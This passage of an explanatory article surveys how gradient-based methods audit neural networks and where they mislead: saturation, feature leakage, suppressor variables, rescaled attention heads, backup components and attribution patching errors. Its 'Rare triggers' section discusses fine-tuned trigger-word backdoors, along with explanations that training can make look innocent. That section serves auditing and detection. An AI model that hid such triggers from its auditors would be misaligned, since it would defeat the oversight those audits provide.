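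The largest model, a version of Llama, lacked one of the clearest signs of spillover. The researchers also acknowledge that a rule spread across many context-specific weight changes might not show up in a single direction.

### What each method needs and costs

All three methods need access to the weights, but they differ in what else the auditor has to provide.

| | NPEFF | Gradient Atoms | GRADIEND |
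|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor supplies | Prompts and a range of possible answers | The fine-tuning documents | Two classes of words, and sentences that use them |
| Behaviour named in advance | No | No | Yes |
| Auditor reads | Groups of prompts | Groups of training documents | A number for each sentence |
| Largest model tested | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion, of which 2.2 million trainable | 3.2 billion weights |

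NPEFF suits an auditor who has a model but not its training data. Its slowest step is calculating the Fisher matrices. At the reported 3.5 seconds per question, the 100,000 topic questions would take about four days on one graphics processor, though many processors can share the work. Gradient Atoms took under half an hour, not counting the time to calculate the rescaling factors, but only because so few weights were trainable. Storing 5,000 gradients for all 4 billion weights would take about 80 terabytes at single precision, compared with 44 gigabytes for the 2.2 million trainable ones. A behaviour that appears in very few of the documents may also not get its own atom.

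GRADIEND learns roughly three numbers for every weight it covers, or about 9 billion for a model with 3 billion weights. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) reduced memory use about threefold by discarding the less important weights beforehand, with little effect on the one feature they checked. They also compared 45 directions in a multilingual model. Directions involving "Muslim" were associated with negative words and with the race terms "Asian" and "Black". An auditor would want to investigate these associations, but they treat the finding as a hypothesis because they ran no null controls.

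### Does the weight change use the model's own route?

A weight change that alters a behaviour may do so through a pathway the model wasn't using. In the linear unit with w = (1, 0) and x = (1, 3), subtracting 0.1 times the weight gradient gives the weights (0.9, −0.3). The output falls from 1 to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and nine-tenths of the drop comes from w₂, which contributed nothing to the original output. Rosser suggests that suppression is easier than amplification because it only has to disrupt one pathway. Another possible explanation, illustrated by this example, is that previously unused weights can cancel an output while leaving the original pathway almost intact.

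Removing the direction from the weights, as one might remove a direction from activations, doesn't settle the matter either. The part of w that lies along (1, 3) is (0.1, 0.3), and subtracting it gives the same weights as before, (0.9, −0.3). A better test is to take the unmodified model and disable the weights that the direction changes most. Here that means setting w₂ to zero. It was already zero, so the output stays at 1, and the auditor learns that the unit was producing it without w₂. The result is harder to interpret in a large network, because disabling many weights can do general damage, and which weights rank highest can depend on how the network is parameterised.

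Other researchers decompose the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for simple components that add up to the original network, with only a few active on any one input. In the linear example, the components would have to add up to (1, 0), the weights the unit actually has. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) lists successors to this method, including one that works on language models. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) is closer to Gradient Atoms. It learns weight directions that reconstruct the gradient of the difference between a model's outputs on two inputs. These directions don't have to add up to the network's weights, so they too can include changes to weights that the model isn't using.

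## When do gradient directions misreport what a model responds to?

A gradient correctly describes how a model responds to a very small change at one input. Auditors usually want to know something broader, and the gradient can then mislead them. It can be zero for a feature that decides the output, or large for one that never affects a prediction in practice. Larger changes, better-chosen inputs or a different output correct many of these errors. The hardest ones to correct arise because two models can behave identically on all the available data and still have different gradients. (Fine ripples, the choice of units and cancellation in averages, which earlier sections covered, cause errors too.)

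### Saturation

The function min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 3 its gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A network's output often flattens like this once the evidence for an answer is strong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, built from one ReLU unit, to show that gradients break the basic requirement that a feature should receive some credit if changing it alone changes the output.

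Averaging over a dataset helps if some of the inputs lie on the slope. With x spread evenly between 0 and 4, a quarter of the gradients are 1 and the AGOP is 0.25. But if all the data lie on flat parts of a function, the AGOP is zero, as in the earlier example of two clusters.

The simplest remedy is to measure the change in output over a larger step (a finite difference), as in the earlier tests on inputs. At x = 3, a downward step has to be longer than 2 to have any effect, so one option is to step to a meaningful value such as the feature's average. This takes little computing for a short list of directions, but the auditor won't test a direction that saturation has kept off the list.

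Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, also detects the slope that the gradient at the input misses. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the derivative is 1 over the first third of the line between them and 0 over the rest. The average derivative is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a credit of 1, which equals the change in output. With any number of features, the credits always add up to this change.

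Integrated gradients can still credit the wrong features. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ gets all the credit because it is smaller than x₂ all along the line from the baseline to the input. Yet setting x₂ alone to 0 would also change the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a related method from economics would split the credit equally, and they regard the choice between the two methods as somewhat subjective. For an auditor who wants to know which features the output depends on, giving x₂ no credit is the same kind of error as the zero gradient.

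Flat regions can also add noise to Integrated Gradients. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) used 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers, and split the line at the point where the output had made 90 per cent of its total change.

| Classifier | Share of the line before the split | Size of the credits after the split, relative to those before |
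|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

The flat part accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but its credits are larger overall. Their sum can be small because positive and negative credits for different pixels mostly cancel. Dropping the flat part's credits made the pixel rankings roughly 10 to 17 per cent more accurate in a deletion test, and less sensitive to small changes in the picture. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the line before trusting the total.

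### Networks with known rules

When an explanation looks odd, the method may have failed or the network may have learned something odd. To tell these apart, some researchers set a network's weights by hand, so that they know what rule it follows. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks to unit tests in software, each of which checks one behaviour.

One of their tests involves features that cancel each other. A simplified version is ReLU(x − 10c), where c is either 0 or 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output and both derivatives are 0, although changing c to 0 would raise the output to 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also assigns both features zero, because the ReLU is off along the whole line from the baseline to the input. A medical model might contain something similar if a normal temperature lowers its estimate of risk, but a recent dose of fever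 medicine cancels that effect.

On the hand-built version of this test, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which tries many combinations of features. On networks trained to do the same task, Integrated Gradients no longer did worse, with an error of 0.060 compared with 0.068 for Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over several units, which makes the whole gradient less likely to vanish. If so, this failure occurs less often in practice than in the hand-built network.

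*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern in a molecule. Checks on millions of real molecules found no errors. In one version, the final step saturates, so the output for any real molecule is exactly 0 or 1. Plain gradients failed completely on this version. Integrated Gradients did much better, and for 11 of the 14 patterns it ranked the atoms in the pattern above all the others in every molecule tested.

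For one of the remaining patterns, the method failed on about 15 per cent of molecules. For another, it failed on two molecules, and the researchers could trace the reason. In one of the two, a carbon atom outside the pattern received more credit than some atoms inside it, though fading that atom in from zero to full strength never changed the output. The atom mattered only partway along the line, where the whole molecule was faint and the network was close to its threshold. Matuszek and colleagues stress that such cases show a failure can happen, and leave open how common it is in trained networks.

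### Rare triggers

Suppose a model does something special on one input in 10,000, and its squared gradient there is 100. This adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the AGOP. An ordinary feature with a squared gradient of 1 on every input adds 1. The rare direction therefore comes far down the list, even though the model responds to it ten times as steeply where it occurs. (The lopsided dataset of Boix-Adsera and colleagues is an extreme case.)

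The sample may contain no inputs that trigger the behaviour. If one input in 10,000 triggers it, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including such an input, and a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 30,000.

If the dataset does contain the rare inputs, an auditor can look for the longest individual gradients before averaging them. An auditor can also compute a separate AGOP on inputs chosen because they might contain the trigger, such as requests that mention a particular company. If one in ten of these inputs sets off the behaviour, the behaviour adds 10 to the matrix, ten times as much as the ordinary feature. Choosing these inputs requires some idea of what the trigger might be.

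Even gradients taken at the right inputs may miss a trigger that works like a switch, because the output can be flat whether or not the trigger is present. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then scored attribution methods by how much of the credit went to that word, with 1 as a perfect score. Removing parts of the prompt and measuring the effect scored 1.000, Shapley value sampling scored 0.669, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. The researchers suggest that the straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients suits text poorly, because there is nothing meaningful between two tokens. On a second version of the model, which obeyed the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

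All of these prompts contained the trigger. Someone who doesn't have the trigger needs different evidence, such as the weight comparison Petrowitsch and colleagues used to find planted backdoors. Even when the trigger is present, removing one word at a time can fail, for instance if the trigger appears twice.

### Freedom in the logits

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to each logit's gradient.

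If a two-class classifier has logits x₁ and −x₁, adding 10x₂ to both changes the gradient of the first logit from (1, 0) to (1, 10), which lies within 6 degrees of the x₂ axis. An auditor who differentiated this logit would conclude that the classifier relies mostly on x₂, although x₂ has no effect on any prediction.

Taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits, as an earlier section recommended, avoids the problem. Here the difference is 2x₁ with or without the added term. In general, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so the probabilities determine its gradient.

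Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers often look sensible because the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures in each class look like. They trained one classifier to strengthen this property and another to weaken it, then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell less when the property had been strengthened and more when it had been weakened.

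They also used each classifier's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in pictures shown to the standard classifier. The strengthened classifier's gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the standard classifier's own did. A gradient map can evidently look right, and even pass a deletion test, partly because it reflects the pictures rather than the model.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients, or to use them only on models with specially regularised gradients. The extra training lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent in the strengthened classifier. Their advice is also broader than the argument about added functions supports, because such functions cancel in logit differences. They also recommend a simpler change, measuring deletion tests by probability or accuracy, because an added function can distort changes in a logit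 too.

Lee and colleagues built a unit test for this problem, using features that add the same amount to every logit. On the hand-built model, every method except DeepLIFT correctly assigned these features zero attribution for the probabilities. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. The researchers traced this error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation at the wrong step. Correcting the step brought the error to zero.

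### Freedom off the data

Suppose x₂ is 0 in every available input. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ then give the same output on all the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10). No test on those inputs could show which function the model computes. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with photographs, because most small changes to the pixels produce something unlike any real photograph. The training data provide little information about how the output should respond to such changes.

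Training can therefore make a model's explanations look innocent without changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

Integrated Gradients can have this problem even when both the baseline and the input are ordinary. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks that detect the same chemical pattern and give identical outputs on real molecules. In their example, Integrated Gradients assigns credit to the right atoms for one network but spreads it to neighbouring atoms for the other. The line from the baseline to the input passes through points that describe, in effect, half an oxygen atom, and the two networks respond differently to those points.

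Whitening removes this freedom when the data lie in a flat subspace. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 0, the whitened AGOP of x₁ + 10x₂ is the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the same as for x₁ alone. Real data often lie near a curved surface, so the directions in which they vary differ from place to place. One option is to whiten separately within groups of similar inputs. Another is to compare the model's outputs for pairs of real inputs, which avoids using invented inputs.

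But if x₂ measures a camera fault that has not yet occurred, whitening hides a response that may worry the auditor, so both the whitened and unwhitened versions are worth keeping. If a direction ranks high only before whitening, the model would respond strongly to changes along it, but the data vary little along it.

### Feature leakage

Suppose each input contains a signal of +1 or −1 in either x₁ or x₂, and 0 in the other. The function x₁ + x₂ then classifies every input correctly. Its gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 1), although x₂ contributes nothing to that output. The gradient correctly shows that a signal in x₂ would change the output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what determined this output.

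Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage, because features that matter for other inputs leak into the explanation for a given input. They demonstrated it with pictures made of two stacked blocks. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was in the top block in half the pictures.

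The networks classified 99.99 per cent of new pictures correctly, and blanking the square hardly ever changed a prediction, so they relied on the digit. Yet their gradients also highlighted the square. When the researchers trained networks on pictures with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This is good evidence that the changing position caused the leakage.

They also proved a version of the result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input consists of d blocks, with the signal in one of the first d/2. If the noise is small enough, some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient that is the same size in all d/2 blocks where the signal could appear and zero in the others, so the gradient doesn't indicate which block holds the signal in a given input.

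For ordinary pictures, Shah and colleagues ranked each picture's pixels by gradient size. They made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, then trained new networks on each. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

| Pictures | Standard training | Robust training |
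|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Top-ranked pixels better | Better by a wider margin |
| Clothing | Mostly no better than a random ranking | Top-ranked pixels better |
| Small photographs, and ImageNet photographs in 10 classes | Top-ranked pixels worse when the datasets kept under 40% | Top-ranked pixels mostly better |

Robust training trains a network on pictures that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible. In the two-block experiment, it removed the leakage, so the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible reason is that a robust network has to ignore small changes in places that hold no signal. If x₁ + x₂ were replaced by a function that is flat near zero in each input and steep only further out, small changes to x₂ at (1, 0) would not affect the output, and the gradient with respect to x₂ would be zero.

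The results on ordinary pictures are weaker evidence about the original networks, because retraining measures the information in the remaining pixels. The positions of the blanked pixels may also reveal the class. The two-block experiment doesn't have this problem, because it tested the original network directly by blanking the square.

That blanking test is also the best remedy for an existing model, because robust training produces a different model, whose gradients may be poor evidence about the one being audited. Leakage is less of a problem for the AGOP, which summarises a whole dataset in which both positions matter. It becomes a problem when someone uses the AGOP to explain a single picture, as when Katakam's maps spread over every position that a moving shape could take.

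### Suppressor variables

Sometimes the gradient correctly describes what the model responds to but misleads about which inputs are informative about the target. The earlier concept detector that subtracted one activation coordinate from another is an example. In general, if x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone and the target is the signal, the best model is x₁ − x₂. Its two weights are equal in size, although x₂ on its own carries no information about the target. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

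The input that contains no signal can even get the larger weight. If x₂ contains the noise at only a tenth of its strength in x₁, the model has to multiply x₂ by 10 to cancel the noise in x₁, and the gradient becomes (1, −10). *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes the general case, in which two inputs share a distractor at different strengths and only one of them contains the signal.

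Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn about the consequences of misreading weights in brain research. In one of their examples, two measurement channels have correlations of 0.83 and 0.04 with the experimental condition. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

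Their remedy for linear models is to replace the weights w with an activation pattern, the covariance of each input with the model's output. This pattern equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The model x₁ − x₂ outputs the signal, which covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0) if the signal has variance 1. In the brain example, the pattern is also proportional to (1, 0), as it should be.

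*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists other attribution methods that also give credit to suppressors, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Removal tests don't expose the problem. A method that highlights x₂ passes them because removing x₂ makes the model less accurate.

This matters when auditors check whether a model uses a protected attribute. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model might subtract an age-related baseline from blood pressure, so age would have a large gradient even though the model's output is unrelated to age. Removing age to make the model fairer could make it less fair, because healthy older patients would then get higher risk scores.

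The example also shows why the effect of editing an input differs from the effect of the real change it represents. Raising only the recorded age lowers the model's output, but when a person actually gets older, their blood pressure rises too, and the two effects cancel.

Remedies for nonlinear models are less settled. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) fits a linear approximation around one input and converts its weights into a pattern. On an image benchmark with known answers, this gave less credit to suppressors than other methods did. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing the correlations between inputs beforehand also helps. In the simplest example, with signal and noise of equal variance, symmetric whitening changes the weights from (1, −1) to a multiple of (2,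 −1), which reduces the suppressor's share of the squared weight from 50 to 20 per cent.

*Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that overlaps an object in an image, where a model may use the watermark only to subtract it from the picture. It argues that watermarks and sharp edges may also be highlighted simply because they stand out, whether or not they carry information about the task. A highlighted watermark could therefore be a shortcut, a suppressor that the model subtracts, or an artefact of the method. Checking whether the watermark predicts the class in the data can identify a possible shortcut, and removing it from test images shows whether the model responds to it.

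An activation pattern can't replace a gradient in an audit, because it measures how strongly the signal appears in each input, not how much the output depends on that input. If the sensor that measures x₂ breaks and reports a constant, the noise returns in full to the output of x₁ − x₂. The gradient (1, −1) shows that the output depends on x₂, but the pattern (1, 0) does not.

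## Do gradient directions reveal the mechanism?

Gradient directions can narrow the search for a network's mechanism, but they can't establish what the mechanism is. Input gradients depend only on the function the network computes, so they are the same for all networks that compute that function, whatever internal steps they use. Gradients taken inside the network depend on those steps, but many also depend on arbitrary choices of scale, and they can give a badly wrong estimate of a component's importance if the component has a backup. Researchers therefore use gradients mainly to choose which components to test, then change those components and measure the effect.

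### Two ways to find the larger number

Suppose a network returns the larger of two numbers, max(a, b). It could do so in at least two ways:

- The "lead" program starts from b and adds the amount by which a exceeds it, if any: b + ReLU(a − b).
- The "halving" program adds the sum of the numbers to the distance between them and halves the result: (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

For a = 5 and b = 3, the lead program computes 3 + 2 and the halving program computes (8 + 2)/2. Both return 5, and they agree on every other input. They therefore have the same input gradients and AGOP, like the two programs for (x₁ + x₂)² in the first section. The gradient is (1, 0) wherever a is larger and (0, 1) wherever b is larger.

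If a is larger on half the inputs, the AGOP has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are equal, so it has no leading direction. Both programs compute the difference between a and b, but the AGOP does not distinguish the direction of that difference from any other.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that no number of trials can establish a claim about a mechanism if another mechanism, for which the claim is false, would produce the same results. They built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain without loops. For every input, the two have the same output probabilities after a fixed delay, so experiments that only set the input and read that output can't tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

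Ordinary training also produces different internal arrangements for the same task. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were 100 per cent accurate. They then measured how many hidden units each network needed to carry the running answer. Ten networks needed two, 19 needed three and one needed four. Equally accurate networks can compute different functions, as the comparison of kernel machines and networks on modular arithmetic also showed, so the input gradients of these 30 networks may differ. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a task has only one natural mechanism.

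### Gradients inside the network

Internal gradients can distinguish the two programs. When a is larger, the gradient of the output with respect to the stored difference is 1 in the lead program and 1/2 in the halving program. But gradients can also differ in this way because networks store a quantity on different scales.

The earlier rescaling of a ReLU unit, which multiplied its input weight by 10 and divided its output weight by 10, is an example. The table shows the effect on a unit with an input of 1.

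| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Input weight | 2 | 20 |
| Output weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Activation | 2 | 20 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient at the unit | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for the output weight | 2 | 20 |
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 |

The gradient at the unit falls tenfold, although the unit's function is unchanged. Other scaling factors could move the unit to any position in a ranking by gradient size.

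Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how much this matters in transformers. An attention head computes which tokens to attend to by multiplying a query matrix by a key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by a factor and dividing the key matrix by the same factor changes no output, but it makes one gradient larger and the other smaller. The matrices that determine what a head reads and writes can be rescaled in the same way. In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads, confirmed that every prediction stayed the same, and ranked the heads by gradient size again. In the median test, only one of the original top three heads remained in the top three. Kim also proved that suitable factors can produce any ranking.

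The choice of scale can affect decisions based on the ranking. In 14 further tests, Kim removed the 15 per cent of heads with the smallest gradients across a whole model. In the most extreme case, a sentiment classifier with its original weights and a rescaled version of it made identical predictions before any heads were removed. Kim removed 22 heads from each, four of which differed between the versions. The rescaled version was still 94.84 per cent accurate, but the original fell to 50.92 per cent, about the level of guessing, so a model's own scale isn't a safe default.

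Kim chose these factors, which are stronger than the imbalances in public models. Balancing the matrices in eight public models required factors between 0.84 and 1.08. But even mild rescaling changed the rankings. In tests on one classifier, the average overlap between the top threes was 0.79 for mild factors and 0.51 for strong ones. Some common tools for compressing models also rescale weights in this way, so an auditor may receive a rescaled model without knowing it.

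Several measurements besides input gradients don't depend on these scales. In all 66 tests, the top three heads were the same before and after rescaling when ranked by the effect of removing each head, by the size of each weight matrix times the size of its gradient, or by gradients computed after balancing the matrices. But a score that doesn't depend on scale can still be a poor guide to importance. Kim found that removing heads according to the balanced ranking could also harm accuracy.

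### When a component has a backup

Even a gradient that doesn't depend on scale describes only the effect of small changes. At a = 1 and b = 0.9, for example, max(a, b) is 1 and its gradient is (1, 0).

| Set to zero | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two numbers, a = 1 and b = 0.9. The gradient with respect to a is 1, which suggests that setting a to zero would lower the output by 1. This is a tenfold overestimate, since the output would fall only to b, a drop of 0.1. The gradient with respect to b is zero, and removing b alone changes nothing, although b would supply nearly the whole output if a were missing. The formula behind SHAP, which averages each number's effect over the possible orders of removal, assigns 0.55 to a and 0.45 to b. An auditor who asks whether the output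 needs a should use the 0.1 drop. One who wants to know every route to the output also has to test removing a and b together.

In attention, a backup can instead make the gradient too small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens with the value 1 and ignores a third with the value 0, so its output is 1. Each token has an attention score, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Lowering the score of one of the first two tokens moves its share to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Lowering both scores moves the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

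In general, the gradient of the output z with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is token k's share and gₖ is the rate at which the output changes with that share. If all the tokens with large shares contribute equally, the differences in the brackets are zero and the gradient almost vanishes, however much those tokens matter together. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

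Whole layers can also compensate for one another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so gives a network a reason to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that compensation for single heads in the model Pythia-1B is common in later layers but incomplete, so removing a head usually still has a small, measurable effect.

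When a component is removed, compensation can come from parts of the network that normally counteract it, as well as from backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 small after the removal of three heads that copy a name into the answer. Two later heads that normally suppress such copying accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery, because they suppressed less when there was less copying.

### Gradient size against removal

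In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied small four-layer transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had 20 components: 16 attention heads and four blocks of ordinary neurons. Ye compared two rankings of these components, one by the size of their weight gradients and one by the accuracy lost when each was removed, using longer lists than the models had seen in training.

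On sorting, the two rankings were nearly reversed for some components. Second-layer heads tended to have large gradients but little effect when removed alone, while last-layer heads tended to show the opposite. The table also shows what happened when Ye removed the two components whose importance gradients most overestimated, or the two whose importance they most underestimated.

| | Reversing | Sorting |
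|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between gradient and removal | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy lost without the overrated pair | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |
| Accuracy lost without the underrated pair | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |

The gradient ranking was poor on sorting, but the correlation was negative in only one of the ten models. The largest loss in the table, 36.4 points, comes from reversing, where gradients did fairly well. Ye also selected the underrated components partly because removing them did a lot of damage, so it isn't surprising that removing them in pairs did too.

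On sorting, removing the "overrated" pair did more harm than removing the underrated pair. The overrated components seem to compensate for one another. Performance fell by 3.1 points on average when one was removed, but by 43.8 when they were removed together. (Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average individual loss, not to the sum of the individual losses.) The large gradients therefore correctly indicated that these components matter as a group, and the single removals were misleading. The study is about as much evidence against testing components one at a time as against gradients.

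The raw gradient sizes may also partly reflect the scale of the weights, since Ye used matrices that Kim's rescaling would affect. Ye expects the mismatch to be worse in large language models, which have more redundancy, but hasn't tested this.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Researchers who look for mechanisms in language models usually use a better gradient-based score than the gradient's raw size. They start from activation patching, which runs the model on two similar prompts with different answers, such as one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. They copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

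Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If h is a component's activation, h′ is its activation on the other prompt and M is the output score, the estimate is

∇ₕM · (h′ − h).

Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't affect this product, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the difference grows. But it is still a straight-line estimate of what may be a large change. With δ = h′ − h, the error is

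½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in attribution patching's estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, across 14 combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

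The component's own nonlinearity is not the main cause. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Normalisation layers don't seem to be the main cause either. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching was not significantly more accurate on a version of GPT-2 small without them.

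Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the method misses important components. The attention softmax can saturate, or a component's direct effect on the output can largely cancel its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10 per cent error in the indirect effect could make the estimate 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, ten times too small.

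Agreement between the estimates and true effects varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of only 0.27 for connections between components, with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation (r = 0.089) for one model that controls a robot from images and instructions.

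Adding the second-order term helps in some cases. On a task where Llama-3.1-8B identifies the right name, the term reduced the error Zhang and Wang measured from 20 to 8 per cent, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to under 4 per cent. On recall of facts, the same five steps only reduced the error from 53 to 49 per cent. For max(a, b), the second derivative is zero at the starting point, so the correction does nothing. With five steps, the estimated drop in the output when a is removed would be 0.2 instead of 1, closer to the true drop of 0.1.

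Exact measurements can also help correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in a test on GPT-2, and that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Researchers can therefore measure the true effects on some prompts and use them to adjust the estimates on others. For factual recall, this reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

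Edin and colleagues instead change the backward pass so that it approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together. Their method had the best average score on a benchmark for finding circuits, the groups of components responsible for a behaviour. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang measured the effect of changing one component alone, which the method doesn't estimate.

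### Gradients as a screen

Defenders of gradients can accept all of this and still recommend them for narrowing the search. Kramár and colleagues rank all the components by attribution patching, the gradient estimate, then work down the list with activation patching, which exposes any false positives. This found the most important components with much less computation than patching everything. On the name task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the gradient ranking alone recovered 95 per cent of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

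Missed components are harder to deal with. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate an upper limit on the largest effect still missing. Zhang and Wang suggest a warning score, the second-order term divided by the estimate. On one model, it flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false.

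These checks don't reliably find backups. The upper limit assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, which they don't in the max(a, b) example. The warning score for a is zero, and patching b alone would have no effect, which would seem to confirm the gradient's wrong result that b doesn't matter. An auditor can instead remove the top-ranked components and compute the gradients again. With a set to zero, the gradient becomes (0, 1), which shows b's effect. In a large model this might take many rounds, but each round needs only a few passes through the network.

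### What would support a claim about mechanism

A list of important components shows where a computation happens, but not what each component does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two basic tests for a proposed circuit. The circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when activations from a different prompt replace those outside it. The survey reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, so other components, including backups, may account for the rest.

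An interchange intervention tests what a component represents. Suppose an auditor thinks that a network finds the larger number by storing a's lead over b and adding it to b. The stored lead should be 2 on the input (5, 3) and 7 on (9, 2), so copying the 7 into the run on (5, 3) should make the output 3 + 7 = 10. The lead program returns 10, but the halving program, which has identical input gradients, returns (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 when its stored distance is replaced with 7.

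He and colleagues used such interventions to test 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, such as the claim that a given number of attention heads is enough to carry an answer, and established 220 of them with a controlled error rate. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold in the claim, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. These claims concern how many components are enough and don't fully describe the steps of the computation.

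Barez and colleagues also recommend checking that a finding holds across random seeds and reworded prompts, that disabling the circuit leaves unrelated behaviours intact, and that people can use the explanation, for instance to debug the model.

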